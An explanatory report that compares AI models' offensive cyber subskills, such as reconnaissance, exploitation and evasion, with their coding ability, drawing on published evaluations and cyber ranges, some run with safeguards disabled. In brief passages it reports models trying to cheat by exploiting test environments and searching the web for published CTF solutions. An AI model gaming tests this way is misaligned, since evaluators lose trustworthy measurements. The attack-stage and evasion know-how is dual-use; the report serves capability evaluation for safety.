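# Which offensive security subskills lag behind general software engineering ability in AI models

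## The parts of a cyber attack and how AI models are tested on them

Offensive security is the work of breaking into computer systems, either with the owner's permission, to find weaknesses before criminals do, or without it. The work involves several *subskills*, and people tend to specialise. Someone who tests websites may not be able to analyse a compiled program, and someone who can break an encryption scheme may not know how to move through a company's network unnoticed. AI developers and governments now test large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, on many of these subskills, because a model that can carry out an attack is useful to criminals as well as defenders.

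The same models have become much better at writing software, and the two trends look connected. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, linked them when it published its results on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in spring 2026. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, AISI regards the attack skills it first saw that April in Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview as a by-product of broader gains in autonomy, reasoning and coding. If hacking skill improves with coding skill, all its parts should improve together, and the question is whether they have.

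AISI's statement is compatible with either answer, since a common cause may not affect every part equally. Finding a bug in source code is close to ordinary programming work, but coding gives little practice in deciding to leave a tempting server alone because someone may be monitoring it. This report uses *lag* to mean that a subskill falls short of software engineering ability in the same models.

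### One intrusion from start to finish

Suppose an intruder wants the customer database of Calder Freight, an invented haulage company, and knows only the company's name. The first step is *reconnaissance*. The intruder lists the company's web addresses, checks which machines can be reached from the internet and reads job adverts to learn what software the staff use. Most of the results are worthless, so sorting them takes as much skill as finding them. One promising lead is an old parcel-tracking site that nobody at Calder seems to maintain.

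The intruder gets *first access* here by attacking a web application, which means sending a site input that its programmers did not expect and working out from the replies what happens inside. The tracking site has a *vulnerability*, a flaw in software or configuration that lets someone do what they should not be able to do. The intruder writes an *exploit*, an input or program that uses the flaw to produce a concrete effect, and can now run commands on Calder's web server. (A deceptive email to an employee might have worked too, but deceiving people has little to do with code.) The server is now a *foothold*, the first machine the intruder controls inside the network. Keeping it takes some system administration, because the access has to survive a restart and the intruder needs a way to send commands and receive their output.

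From there the intruder looks for *credentials*, the passwords and keys that people and machines use to identify themselves. Finding them requires knowing where systems store secrets. A backup script on the server contains a credential, but its account has few rights, so the next stage is *privilege escalation*, moving from limited to administrative rights on a system. This requires detailed knowledge of how an operating system grants permissions. *Lateral movement*, using access to one machine to gain access to another, requires the same kind of knowledge about a whole network, including which machines trust which accounts. Two machines later, the intruder reaches the *objective*, the database, and copies it.

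Security professionals have standard ways of dividing an attack into parts. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) describes two of them. The one from the arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin divides an attack into reconnaissance, weaponization (preparing the tools), delivery, exploitation, installation, command and control, and actions on objectives. MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue of attacker behaviour from real incidents, sorts that behaviour into goals and the techniques that serve them. Researchers apply the labels loosely, so two scores under the same label can cover quite different tasks. *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (Guo, Potter and colleagues, 2025) puts privilege escalation under command and control, while *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), from the Frontier Model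 Forum, an association of AI developers, gives lateral movement as an example of privilege escalation.

Some subskills are useful at several stages of an attack. *Code auditing* is reading source code to find vulnerabilities. *Reverse engineering* is working out what a compiled program does without its source code, and *binary exploitation* uses a flaw in such a program, often in how it handles memory, to the attacker's advantage. *Cryptographic attacks* target encryption, digital signatures and scrambled passwords. At Calder, auditing the tracking site's code could have replaced the blind probing, and exploiting a flaw in a compiled service might have yielded administrative rights. In practice, attacks combine different skills. Two OpenAI models used protocol analysis, cryptography and knowledge of operating-system internals to break into a simulated Windows network in tests that AISI published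 in December 2026, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

*Operational tradecraft* is the practical judgement needed to run an intrusion, from the first scan to the last copied file. It includes timing, deciding what to leave alone, and *evasion*, which means not triggering security monitoring.

| Subskill | Where it enters an attack | What everyday coding exercises least |
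|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Before access, and again on each new machine | Judging which of many leads matter |
| Web application attacks | Mostly first access | Probing a running system from outside, often without its code |
| Code auditing | Wherever source code is available | Looking for a flaw when no error report points to one |
| Reverse engineering and binary exploitation | First access, privilege escalation | Recovering logic from machine code; exact control of memory |
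| Cryptographic attacks | Credentials, logins, protected traffic | Mathematical reasoning |
| Privilege escalation and lateral movement | After the foothold | Knowing how systems grant rights and trust each other |
| Multi-stage operations | The whole attack | Tracking what each of many machines makes possible |
| Operational tradecraft | The whole attack | Acting while someone may be watching |

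Writing a *patch*, a code change that removes a vulnerability without breaking the program, is a defensive task. It is still a useful comparison because it applies ordinary coding to the flaws that attackers use.

### The kinds of test

*The Next Generation of Cyber Evaluations*, by Irregular, a company that builds tests for OpenAI and Anthropic, describes how the field moved from multiple-choice questions to puzzles from hacking competitions, then to single realistic tasks and finally to chained scenarios. Hands-on tests are needed because a model that can answer questions about lateral movement may not be able to carry it out.

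The most common test is the *capture-the-flag task* (CTF), a self-contained puzzle that a model solves by recovering a hidden string, the flag. AISI has a suite of 95 CTFs at four levels of difficulty. The Decoder lists reverse engineering, exploiting memory flaws, attacking cryptography and unpacking disguised malware among the skills in the advanced tasks. Evaluators can sort CTFs by subskill, which makes them the most convenient tests for comparing subskills. But puzzle designers guarantee that a solution exists and have usually removed irrelevant details. The Frontier Model Forum adds that the model receives an explicit objective, whereas a real attacker faces ambiguity, and that solutions to public challenges may be in its training data. CTFs can also reach *saturation*, where scores are so near the maximum that the test no longer separates models. Every leading model has solved all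 of AISI's basic tasks since at least February 2026.

Other tests use vulnerabilities already found in real software instead of invented puzzles. ExploitBench supplies the vulnerability and requires a complete exploit, according to NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). AISI and its American counterpart CAISI used it in July 2026 to assess the model Kimi K3. CyberGym, which Anthropic has cited in its own assessments, and CVE-Bench, which OpenAI has cited in its own, also start from known flaws. The code is realistic, but a model has an advantage if the flaw appeared in its training data. Because someone else has already found the flaw, these tests also tell evaluators much more about a model's ability to exploit vulnerabilities than about its ability to find them.

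Testers can give a model real software and ask it to find a *zero-day*, a vulnerability unknown to the software's maintainers. Because nobody has reported the flaw, the model can't rely on a leaked answer. Guo and colleagues note that AI-driven systems found and patched zero-days in real programs during AIxCC, a competition run by the American defence research agency DARPA. But nobody knows how many flaws the software contains, so testers can't calculate a success rate to compare directly with a coding score. If a model finds nothing, the model may be weak or the code may be well written.

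A *cyber range* is a simulated network of several machines on which a model can attempt a whole attack. One range, AISI's The Last Ones, has 32 steps across four sections of a network and about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it. The model starts without credentials and has to find vulnerabilities, steal passwords, move laterally and reach a protected database, much as at Calder. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* acknowledges that AISI's ranges, including this one, had no active defenders and no penalty for actions that would set off alarms.

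AISI has since closed part of that gap. Its Zero Energy range has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted route to the target, and two models solved it in every completed run, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). AISI had disabled their *safeguards*, the refusal training and filters that stop a deployed model from helping with attacks. Help Net Security reports that the range ran automated protection on its machines but had no security team and no incident response, human or AI, so nobody would respond if a model set off an alarm. The range was also small, with no cloud identity services and no real users.

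Evaluators have never covered the stages of an attack evenly. In 2025 Guo and colleagues judged benchmark coverage "very limited" for delivery, exploitation and installation, and for command and control. Cyber ranges have since filled some of these gaps, but it is still easy to assume that models lack a skill when it simply hasn't been tested.

### Success checks, budgets, attempts and harnesses

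An automatic test needs a *success check*, the signal that tells a model or an evaluator whether an attempt worked. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, used these for coding and cyber tests:

| Test | Field | Success check | Tasks | Maximum tokens per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench 2.0 | Software: command-line work | Unit tests, pass or fail | 86 | 10 million |
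| SWE-Bench Pro | Software: real-world engineering | Unit tests, pass or fail | 100 | 30 million |
| AISI's CTF tasks | Cyber | Flag, found or not | 71 | 50 million |
| The Last Ones | Cyber | Share of 32 milestones | 1 | 100 million |

Unit tests are small programs that check whether code behaves as intended. A model that gets nine tenths of the way through a CTF scores zero, while the same progress on the cyber range would earn most of the marks, so percentages from the two tests aren't comparable. A pass can also be misleading, because every model that AISI checked for cheating attempted it, for instance by exploiting the test environment instead of solving the task.

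Test scores can also depend on whether the model is told if its answers are right. McFadyen and colleagues ran their coding, mathematics and medical tests both with this feedback after each submission and without it, when the model learned only that its answer was saved. Feedback helped most on SWE-Bench Pro and a set of expert-knowledge questions, where it could guide further search. The cyber data came only from runs with feedback. Real attacks provide some feedback, since an exploit either opens a way in or fails, but a silent alarm gives the attacker none. AISI's *More compute, more capability* suggests that extra computation helps most where a model can check its own work, and less where feedback is absent, delayed or noisy, though AISI still lists this as an open question. If this is right, reconnaissance and evasion are reasonable places to look for a lag, because a model may never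 learn what it overlooked or who noticed it.

The *token budget* is the amount of text a model may read and write in one attempt, counted in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. AISI finds that models need more tokens for tasks that would take a skilled human longer: thousands for a one-minute task, millions for an hour-long task, and billions for a week-long task. A fixed budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. No model in AISI's tests completed The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens, and in AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, models solved about 8% of the tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million. Coding scores also rise by roughly 25% on the two software tests in the table when the budget goes from 1 million to 10 million. Comparing a cyber score at a small budget with a coding score at a large one can therefore show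 a lag that doesn't exist.

Results vary by chance, so evaluators repeat each attempt, typically five times for AISI's harder CTFs and ten for recent models on The Last Ones. Ten runs give only a rough estimate of the success rate. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.5 completed that range in two of ten attempts, while AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports three. An average also measures reliability, but an attacker may need to succeed only once. Irregular has proposed measuring the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. For example, if two of ten attempts succeed and each attempt costs $10, the cost per success is $50.

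The *harness* is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and a loop in which to act. The harness used by McFadyen and colleagues provided a command line and Python, and it replaced the older parts of a long session with a summary so that the model could continue. In early 2025, Rodriguez and colleagues gave Gemini 2.0 Flash up to 30 interactions per challenge, each a single command, and it solved 11 of 50 challenges. Its success rate was 40% for operational security, which included evasion, 30% for malware development, 11% for reconnaissance and 6% for vulnerability exploitation. The low exploitation score is surprising if hacking ability follows coding ability, because exploitation seems closer to coding. Rodriguez and colleagues suspect that the operational security tasks depended less on long sequences of perfect syntax, so the form of the tasks may have shaped the ranking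 as much as their subject did. Models have since far exceeded these scores, but it is still difficult to tell whether a low score reflects a weak skill or an awkward test.

### What counts as software engineering ability

This report compares offensive subskills with general software engineering ability, which means writing, debugging and changing real code over long tasks. Coding benchmarks such as SWE-Bench Pro measure this ability as the share of tasks a model solves. METR, a research non-profit, measures it as a *time horizon*, which is the length of task, in the time a skilled human would need, that a model completes at a stated success rate, such as 50% or 80%. AISI calls the skillset METR measures "related to cyber, but broader".

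Hacking and coding skills overlap, which makes them hard to compare. An exploit is a program, and much of the work on a CTF is fixing one's own scripts. The Frontier Model Forum lists SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, among the cyber benchmarks its members cite, and Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI all use it. A high coding score is a reasonable rough warning that a model may be dangerous, but using it to judge whether hacking ability keeps pace with coding ability would mean comparing coding with itself.

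## How to tell whether a subskill lags behind coding

To compare a model's coding with its hacking, an evaluator needs tasks that are equally hard in both fields. Writing a web server and breaking into one have no common unit of difficulty, so evaluators mostly use the time a skilled human needs. A coding task and an attack that each take a specialist an hour count as equally hard, even if one is much easier for a model. The lag can then be measured as the gap in success rates between the two fields, the number of months by which hacking trails coding, or the ratio of the model's time horizons in each.

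### Gap, delay and horizon ratio

Let P(T) be the share of tasks of human length T that a model solves. The *gap* compares the same model's results in the two fields at one date:

gap at length T = P(T) in coding − P(T) in the subskill

If a model solves 80% of hour-long coding tasks and 50% of hour-long web attacks, the gap at one hour is 30 percentage points.

The *delay* compares dates. It requires a fixed level of performance, such as solving half of all hour-long tasks, and the date when the best model of the day first reached it in each field:

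delay = date the subskill reached the level − date coding reached it

The *horizon ratio* compares a model's time horizons in the two fields at the same success rate:

horizon ratio = time horizon in coding ÷ time horizon in the subskill

A ratio of 10 means that the model copes with coding tasks ten times as long as the attacks it copes with.

METR finds a time horizon by fitting a curve to a model's successes and failures. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, give the equation behind its original headline figures:

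log(P / (1 − P)) = α − β log₂(T)

α is higher for more capable models, and β sets how fast success falls each time the task length doubles. At 50% success the left side is zero, so the horizon is 2 to the power α/β. To measure T, METR typically had about four software engineers attempt each task and averaged the times of those who succeeded. For 29% of the tasks, it had no usable timings and used an expert's value.

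The same lag can look large or small depending on the measure. Suppose that a model's horizon is 60 minutes in coding and 6 minutes in some subskill, and that β is 1 in both. The horizon ratio is 10 at any success rate, but the gap in success rate is 68 percentage points on 20-minute tasks, 7 on one-minute tasks and 5 on eight-hour tasks. The last two gaps are small because the model nearly always solves one-minute tasks in both fields and nearly always fails eight-hour ones. A gap is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the length of the tasks. If coding has improved steadily, the delay equals the doubling time of the coding horizon multiplied by log₂ of the ratio. With a ratio of 10 and a doubling time of seven months, the delay is about 23 months.

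Ratios can also mislead, because equal multiples may not be equally hard. Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models, replacing the straight line in log₂(T) with a flexible curve, and found that difficulty for the models hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A tenfold lag on short tasks could be easier to close than a threefold lag on long ones. METR's tasks are software tasks, and cyber tasks may have no such flat stretch, or may have one at different task lengths. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026), which applies METR's method to mathematics problems, warns that horizons depend on the human baseline and the family of tasks.

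### The trends in coding and in cyber as a whole

Nguyen and Fithian give a coding horizon of 4 minutes for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. AISI calculates from METR's data that the 80% horizon for software has doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024. METR has since run short of tasks that are long enough. It calls measurements above 16 hours "unstable", and Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to reach that range, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*.

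SWE-bench, the source of SWE-bench Verified, is also becoming less useful for telling systems apart. In late 2024, the best harnesses raised success on it by almost 40% over a basic harness. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* finds that this advantage has since shrunk and lists saturation as a possible reason. The coding results in *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's September 2026 announcement of that model, don't include SWE-bench Verified.

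For cyber tasks, AISI estimated in November 2025 that the horizon was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, at 80% success with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. Leaving out any single model gives an estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months, a range that includes the 4.2 months for software. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 later scored well above both trends, and AISI could not tell whether they were exceptions or the start of a faster trend.

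Cyber ability can still lag behind coding when their time horizons have similar doubling times, because two horizons that double at the same rate keep the same ratio, whether that ratio is 1 or 10. Doubling times of 4.2 and 4.7 months would widen the ratio by only about 23% in a year.

AISI's trend also can't reveal a weak subskill, because it combines reverse engineering, web exploitation and other skills into one horizon. Splitting it by skill would not work for long tasks, because only six tasks take an expert eight hours or more. Those six are also no longer hard for the strongest models. Even with the token cap, Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt.

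*AI Task Length Horizons in Offensive Cybersecurity* (Peters, 2025), an early attempt at a horizon ratio by a self-funded software engineer, applied METR's method to five sets of cyber tasks. It found that the best models of mid-2025 had a 50% horizon of 6 minutes and that the horizon was doubling about every five months. METR's figure for software was about 60 minutes, so the ratio was about 10. At the seven-month doubling time METR had then reported for software, cyber was about 23 months behind. That estimate roughly fits GPT-4's 4-minute software horizon in March 2023.

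Much of this lag may come from how long humans were recorded as taking on each task. For the hardest tasks, *AI Task Length Horizons in Offensive Cybersecurity* uses the time of the first team to solve each one in an international competition, whereas METR timed hired professionals. Faster humans make a task count as shorter, which shortens the model's horizon. Peters estimated most of the other times with help from an AI model. Each model also had only one attempt per task and, on the CTFs, at most 25 tool calls. Peters thinks part of the lag is real, because one wrong step can make an exploit fail without any sign of why, while faulty code usually leaves something to debug.

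AISI used expert estimates of human time in both fields and got a very different result for the same period. By mid-2025, the 50% horizon it measured for cyber tasks was over an hour, and models were solving over 40% of software tasks that take a human at least an hour. On those figures, the ratio is close to 1 and the delay is close to zero. The other method put cyber about two years behind coding, so a horizon ratio is of little use unless the human times for both fields come from comparable people.

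*Extending Cyber Task Horizons* (Peters, 2025) proposed to fix several of these faults with three to five runs per task, real vulnerabilities alongside the puzzles, and time estimates from a paid security professional. Peters writes in *3 months career transition into AI safety research software engineering* that this work led to the founding of a non-profit, Lyptus Research. Lyptus then ran a larger study with ten security professionals. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024 and a 50% horizon of about three hours for Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, with a budget of two million tokens. The three-hour horizon replaces the 6-minute figure, but it also covers cyber as a whole rather than individual subskills.

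Some figures in months measure something other than a lag behind coding. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* combines about fifteen cyber benchmarks into an index and puts Mythos Preview roughly 7 months ahead of trend, which compares cyber ability with its own past. The figure also mostly reflects skill at building exploits, because that is what most of the benchmarks test.

### A worked example with two OpenAI models

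Results for individual subskills rarely include how long the tasks take humans, so the evidence is often just a set of percentages. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) gives such percentages for GPT-5.6 Sol and the newer GPT-6 Astra. Irregular ran both models on its Atomic Challenges, 22 self-contained tasks in network attack simulation, vulnerability research and exploitation, and evasion. The write-up doesn't give the token budget or the safeguard setting for these runs.

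Gains in percentage points are hard to compare here, because Sol had already reached 94% in network attack simulation and Astra could add at most 6. The share of remaining failures that the newer model removed takes account of this:

share removed = (new score − old score) ÷ (100 − old score)

For evasion, the calculation is (52 − 51) ÷ (100 − 51), or about 2%. The same calculation works for the two models' coding scores, which are available from OpenAI and, independently, from Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares models.

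| Test | Source | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Share of remaining failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network attack simulation | Irregular | 94% | 100% | All |
| Vulnerability research and exploitation | Irregular | 85% | 100% | All |
| Evasion | Irregular | 51% | 52% | 2% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (command-line work) | OpenAI | 37.3% | 57.9% | 33% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Artificial Analysis | 37% | 56% | 30% |
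| DeepSWE (software engineering) | OpenAI | 72.7% | 74.1% | 5% |
| DeepSWE | Artificial Analysis | 72% | 68% | None; failures rose by 14% |

Evasion improved far less than the other two attack domains. Whether it improved less than coding depends on the coding test. Compared with the gain on Terminal-Bench, evasion seems to have barely improved, but Astra's DeepSWE score rose only slightly in OpenAI's runs and fell in Artificial Analysis's runs. A coding test on which two models score about the same is a poor standard for judging whether another skill has kept up with coding.

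The small number of tasks also limits the conclusion. Irregular doesn't give a count for each domain, but an even split would leave about seven evasion tasks, so a single task going from never solved to always solved would raise the average by about 14 points. A one-point rise is therefore no sign of progress, and Astra could be somewhat better at evasion in general without scoring noticeably higher on these tasks.

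Irregular also did not match the domains for difficulty, so Astra's scores of 100% for exploitation and 52% for evasion do not show a 48-point gap in skill. Harder exploitation tasks would have lowered the first score. Astra failed most of the challenges in FrontierCyber, Irregular's suite of attacks on real systems, so such tasks exist.

The lack of change in the evasion score is more informative than the score itself. On METR's curve, an improvement that lifts a score from 85% to 98% would lift one of 51% to about 90%. If all three domains depended on the same ability, and the evasion tasks were of middling difficulty for Sol, evasion should have shown the largest jump. But an average near 50% can also come from a mixture of tasks that a model nearly always solves and tasks that it never does. Astra solved 20 of the 22 tasks at least once, and because it averaged 100% in the other two domains,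 the two it never solved must both be evasion tasks. The evasion tasks were therefore such a mixture to some extent, and even a large general improvement might have moved their average only a little.

The Atomic Challenges therefore support only the claim that the other attack tasks got easier for the newer model and these evasion tasks did not. They can't be used to calculate a delay or a horizon ratio.

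### Unequal difficulty, saturation and leaked tasks

Cybench, a public set of 40 CTFs from professional-level competitions, shows how easily unequal difficulty passes for a difference between subskills. Zhang, Perry and colleagues (2024), in *Cybench*, tested eight models of that year, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with one attempt per task and at most 15 steps. They also recorded how long the first human team had needed for each task in the original competition. The models solved nothing that had taken humans more than 11 minutes. Counting a task as solved if at least one of the eight models solved it gives these results:

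| Category | All tasks: solved | Tasks of up to about 11 minutes: solved |
|---|---|---|
| Forensics | 2 of 4 | 2 of 3 |
| Reverse engineering | 2 of 6 | 2 of 2 |
| Cryptography | 3 of 16 | 3 of 4 |
| Web security | 1 of 8 | 1 of 2 |
| Miscellaneous | 0 of 4 | No such tasks |
| Binary exploitation | 0 of 2 | No such tasks |

The middle column puts binary exploitation last and cryptography well below reverse engineering, mostly because of the mix of tasks. Only a quarter of the cryptography tasks were short, and the quicker of the two exploitation tasks had taken a human team 42 minutes. Among short tasks, models solved three of four in cryptography and two of two in reverse engineering, which is too few to tell the categories apart. The zero for exploitation also doesn't count partial progress. When Zhang and colleagues split the tasks into intermediate questions, three models answered three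 of the four questions for the 42-minute task.

These scores are long out of date. Peters notes that by November 2025 Anthropic was reporting a success rate of about 82% for Claude Opus 4.5 on a subset of Cybench. An evaluator still risks the same mistake when breaking down test results by category without checking how hard each category is.

Rising scores bring the opposite problem, because saturation hides real differences. If a model scores 99% in both coding and web attacks, the measured gap is zero, even if the two skills would be far apart on harder tasks. Horizon ratios have the same problem. Mythos Preview is beyond METR's reliable range in software and solves all the longest tasks in AISI's cyber suite, so both horizons could be much longer than measured and their ratio could be almost anything. David Slater of Armadin, which uses AI agents to test its clients' defences, said in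 Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* that his firm had judged public cyber benchmarks "totally saturated" by the last quarter of 2025.

Public tasks that have leaked into training data can also inflate scores. Zhang and colleagues cite a case from another set of CTFs, in which a version of Claude 3 beat the median human score on the 2022 finals of a student competition but scored zero on the 2023 finals, which took place after its training data ended. A model with internet access can look up the answers. *AI Task Length Horizons in Offensive Cybersecurity* describes models searching the web for published solutions until Peters restricted their network access.

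To test for leakage in exploit development, OpenAI built a version of ExploitBench using vulnerabilities from June to August 2026. With production safeguards off, Astra scored 100% on the original benchmark but 39.0% on the recent vulnerabilities, and Sol fell from 78.5% to 5.5%. The recent vulnerabilities may be harder to exploit, so leakage may not explain the whole drop. The original scores would still have been a poor guide to how well the models exploit new vulnerabilities.

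Test solutions that leak into a model's training data can inflate either its coding score or its attack score. Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* explains that the company keeps its self-contained tasks private and designs them to avoid overlap with public challenges. If an evaluator compares results on private attack tasks with results on a coding benchmark built from public code, memorised solutions may raise the coding score but not the attack score. The attack skill would then seem to lag even if the model were equally good at both.

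## Reconnaissance and finding hidden entry points

Reconnaissance involves two different jobs. *Scanning* means running standard tools against a target and reading their output, such as lists of open ports and software versions. *Open search* means deciding where a weakness may lie when no tool has reported one. At Calder Freight, a scanner would have listed the parcel-tracking site among many other addresses. Open search starts with guessing that a neglected site deserves attention and continues on the site's pages that appear only after a visitor logs in or books a delivery.

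Scanning resembles ordinary scripting, because the tools have documented commands and usually print an error when a command is wrong. Open-ended search for hidden entry points has no specification, and a model may never learn what it missed, so any lag behind coding should be larger there. But few tests score this kind of search separately. According to the survey *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (2026), most automated systems for penetration testing (authorised hacking to find weaknesses) include reconnaissance as their first phase. A reconnaissance failure can therefore look like a failure of the whole attack.

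### Scanning and recognising known flaws

Models could already handle much routine scanning by 2025. *From Capabilities to Performance* (Huang, Dave et al., 2025) tested GPT-4, Claude and other systems on practice machines. GPT-4 and Claude did well in structured, rule-driven phases, but performance fell sharply in multi-step work. The reconnaissance tasks included network scans, which are highly structured. *PentestEval* (Yang, Cheng et al., 2025) left information gathering to a fixed set of tools and scored models only on what they did with the results. Nine models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7, averaged only about 0.25 at choosing which weakness to attack next and about the same at writing exploits, so their judgement was no weaker than their exploit coding on that test.

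Interpreting a scan's results can be harder than running the scan. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) tested ten professionals and several AI systems on a live university network of about 8,000 machines. ARTEMIS, the researchers' own harness, came second overall, ahead of nine of the ten professionals. But it reported logging in with default passwords when the server had only returned it to the login page, because it took the reply's "200 OK" code for success. A person viewing the page in a browser would have seen the login form again.

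*Decoupling Reconnaissance and Exploitation* (Yu, Li et al., 2026) scored finding flaws and exploiting them separately. Five systems running Gemini 3 Pro attacked 50 web applications with known flaws. Each system first had to name the flaw by its identifier in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. If it failed, the researchers gave it the identifier and let it attempt the exploit.

The study's headline comparison of 90% success for exploitation with about 50% for reconnaissance exaggerates the difference, because the 90% comes from a system with access to a knowledge base of tested exploit templates and the 50% from systems without it. Without the knowledge base, the five systems named 48% to 58% of the flaws and exploited 48% to 66%. With it, they named 84% to 90% and exploited 62% to 90%, so they did at least as well at reconnaissance as at exploitation. Naming a catalogued flaw largely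 means matching version numbers and other clues to a list, and having the list made a large difference.

### Google DeepMind's framework

Rodriguez and colleagues at Google DeepMind wanted to know which phases of an attack cost the attacker most, since AI could save the most there. They studied more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks and picked seven common types of attack, including phishing and SQL injection (slipping database commands into a website's input). Ten of Google's security experts then estimated what 13 major past attacks, including Stuxnet and WannaCry, would cost a median colleague to repeat without AI. A phase counted as a bottleneck if it made up at least 10% of the total cost. Reconnaissance was a bottleneck in seven of the 13 attacks and averaged 19% of the cost, second to weaponization at 36%.

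The team chose its 50 challenges to cover these bottlenecks. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 11% on reconnaissance, which covered research in public sources, mapping networks and judging which findings mattered. One success in nine tasks would give 11%, so the score may rest on very few tasks. Across all the challenges, the model often used wrong or invented command options, and it repeated small variations of a failed approach. These are largely scripting errors, and 40 of the 50 challenges were of medium or hard difficulty. The model also had little room to explore, with only 30 commands per challenge. The score is therefore weak evidence about open search, even for a model from early 2025.

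### AgentCyberRange and its hints

*AGENTCYBERRANGE* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark published in June 2026 from Fudan University, is the most detailed test of open search. It has a web track and a network track. The web track contains 110 vulnerabilities in 15 real applications, such as WordPress. Eighteen were zero-days, 56 were publicly known, and the researchers planted the other 36 behind normal application steps so that a model would have to explore to reach them. The network track has eight cyber ranges with 156 internal machines, 113 of which are decoys.

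Each of the six AI systems had 150 steps per web application and 500 per range, with a two-hour limit and no fixed token budget. The researchers accessed the models through commercial services and excluded 12 network runs in which Claude Opus 4.7 refused to continue. To score on the web track, a system had to produce a real effect through the right page, such as reading a secret value from the database. On the network track, it had to leave a marker file on each machine it took over.

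The researchers ran every task at three levels of information:

| Level | Web track | Network track |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Address of the application | Address of the entry point |
| 1 | Also which pages are vulnerable | Also a map of the internal network |
| 2 | Also the type of flaw on each page | Also specific known flaws or other weaknesses, such as where leaked passwords are |

At Level 0 on the web track, a system has to find the vulnerable page, work out which input to attack and build the exploit. The Level 1 hint removes the need to find the page, and the Level 2 hint removes the need to diagnose the flaw. On the network track, the Level 1 hint removes most of the mapping, and the Level 2 hint removes much of the search for weak points. The table shows the average success rate over three runs.

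| Model | Web 0 | Web 1 | Web 2 | Network 0 | Network 1 | Network 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 16.1% | 32.1% | 33.0% | 31.7% | 32.5% | 46.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 14.6% | 20.6% | 23.9% | 15.0% | 10.6% | 30.1% |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 12.4% | 21.5% | 20.0% | 13.0% | 13.0% | 17.9% |
| GLM-5.1 | 8.2% | 14.9% | 14.9% | 11.4% | 10.6% | 14.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.2% | 14.6% | 20.6% | 12.2% | 10.6% | 16.2% |
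| Kimi 2.6 | 3.0% | 12.1% | 10.0% | 5.7% | 6.5% | 13.0% |

GPT-5.5 ran in OpenAI's Codex harness, and Qwen and Kimi in their developers' own. The other three used Anthropic's Claude Code.

On the web track, every system did better when told which pages were vulnerable, and GPT-5.5's success rate doubled. Adding the type of flaw raised GPT-5.5's rate by less than one percentage point, and only DeepSeek V4 Pro improved much. GPT-5.5's main difficulty before exploitation was therefore reaching the right page.

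The results were different on the network track, where a map of the network helped almost none of the systems, probably because mapping is mostly scanning, which they could already do. Their scores rose when the hints pointed to specific weaknesses. Liu and colleagues found that the systems wasted many steps on machines with no exploitable flaw, whereas an experienced tester would have decided which machines to try first. But the Level 2 hint also helps with exploitation, so better search can't explain the whole gain.

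### How much of the failure is failure to find

The hints allow a rough estimate of how many flaws a system could have exploited but never found:

missed share = 1 − (success without the location ÷ success with the location)

On the web track, GPT-5.5 missed about 50% of the flaws that it could exploit when told where they were (1 − 16.1 ÷ 32.1). The missed share was 29% for Opus 4.7, between 42% and 45% for Qwen, GLM and DeepSeek, and 75% for Kimi.

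Telling GPT-5.5 which pages contained the flaws lowered its failure rate from 84% to 68%, eliminating only about a fifth of its failures. In some of the remaining failures, it may not have found the vulnerable input, since a page can have many inputs and the hint doesn't say which one is vulnerable. In others, it couldn't exploit the flaw, and the next section covers how this varies with the type of flaw.

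The estimate could also be too high. With a hint, a model knows that a page has a flaw, so it has good reason to keep trying after several failures. Models without hints also spent some of their effort finding flaws outside the benchmark's list, which earned no credit. For example, GPT-5.5 found a zero-day in ComfyUI, a popular tool for building image-generation workflows.

The test by Yu and colleagues gives a comparable figure for known flaws. Without the knowledge base, the five systems exploited 142 of 250 targets once they had the right identifier. In 51 cases, a system exploited a flaw that it had failed to name. If all 51 belong to these runs, the systems missed 36% of the flaws they could exploit. The applications and models differ, but it makes sense that systems would miss fewer flaws when the flaws are in a public catalogue.

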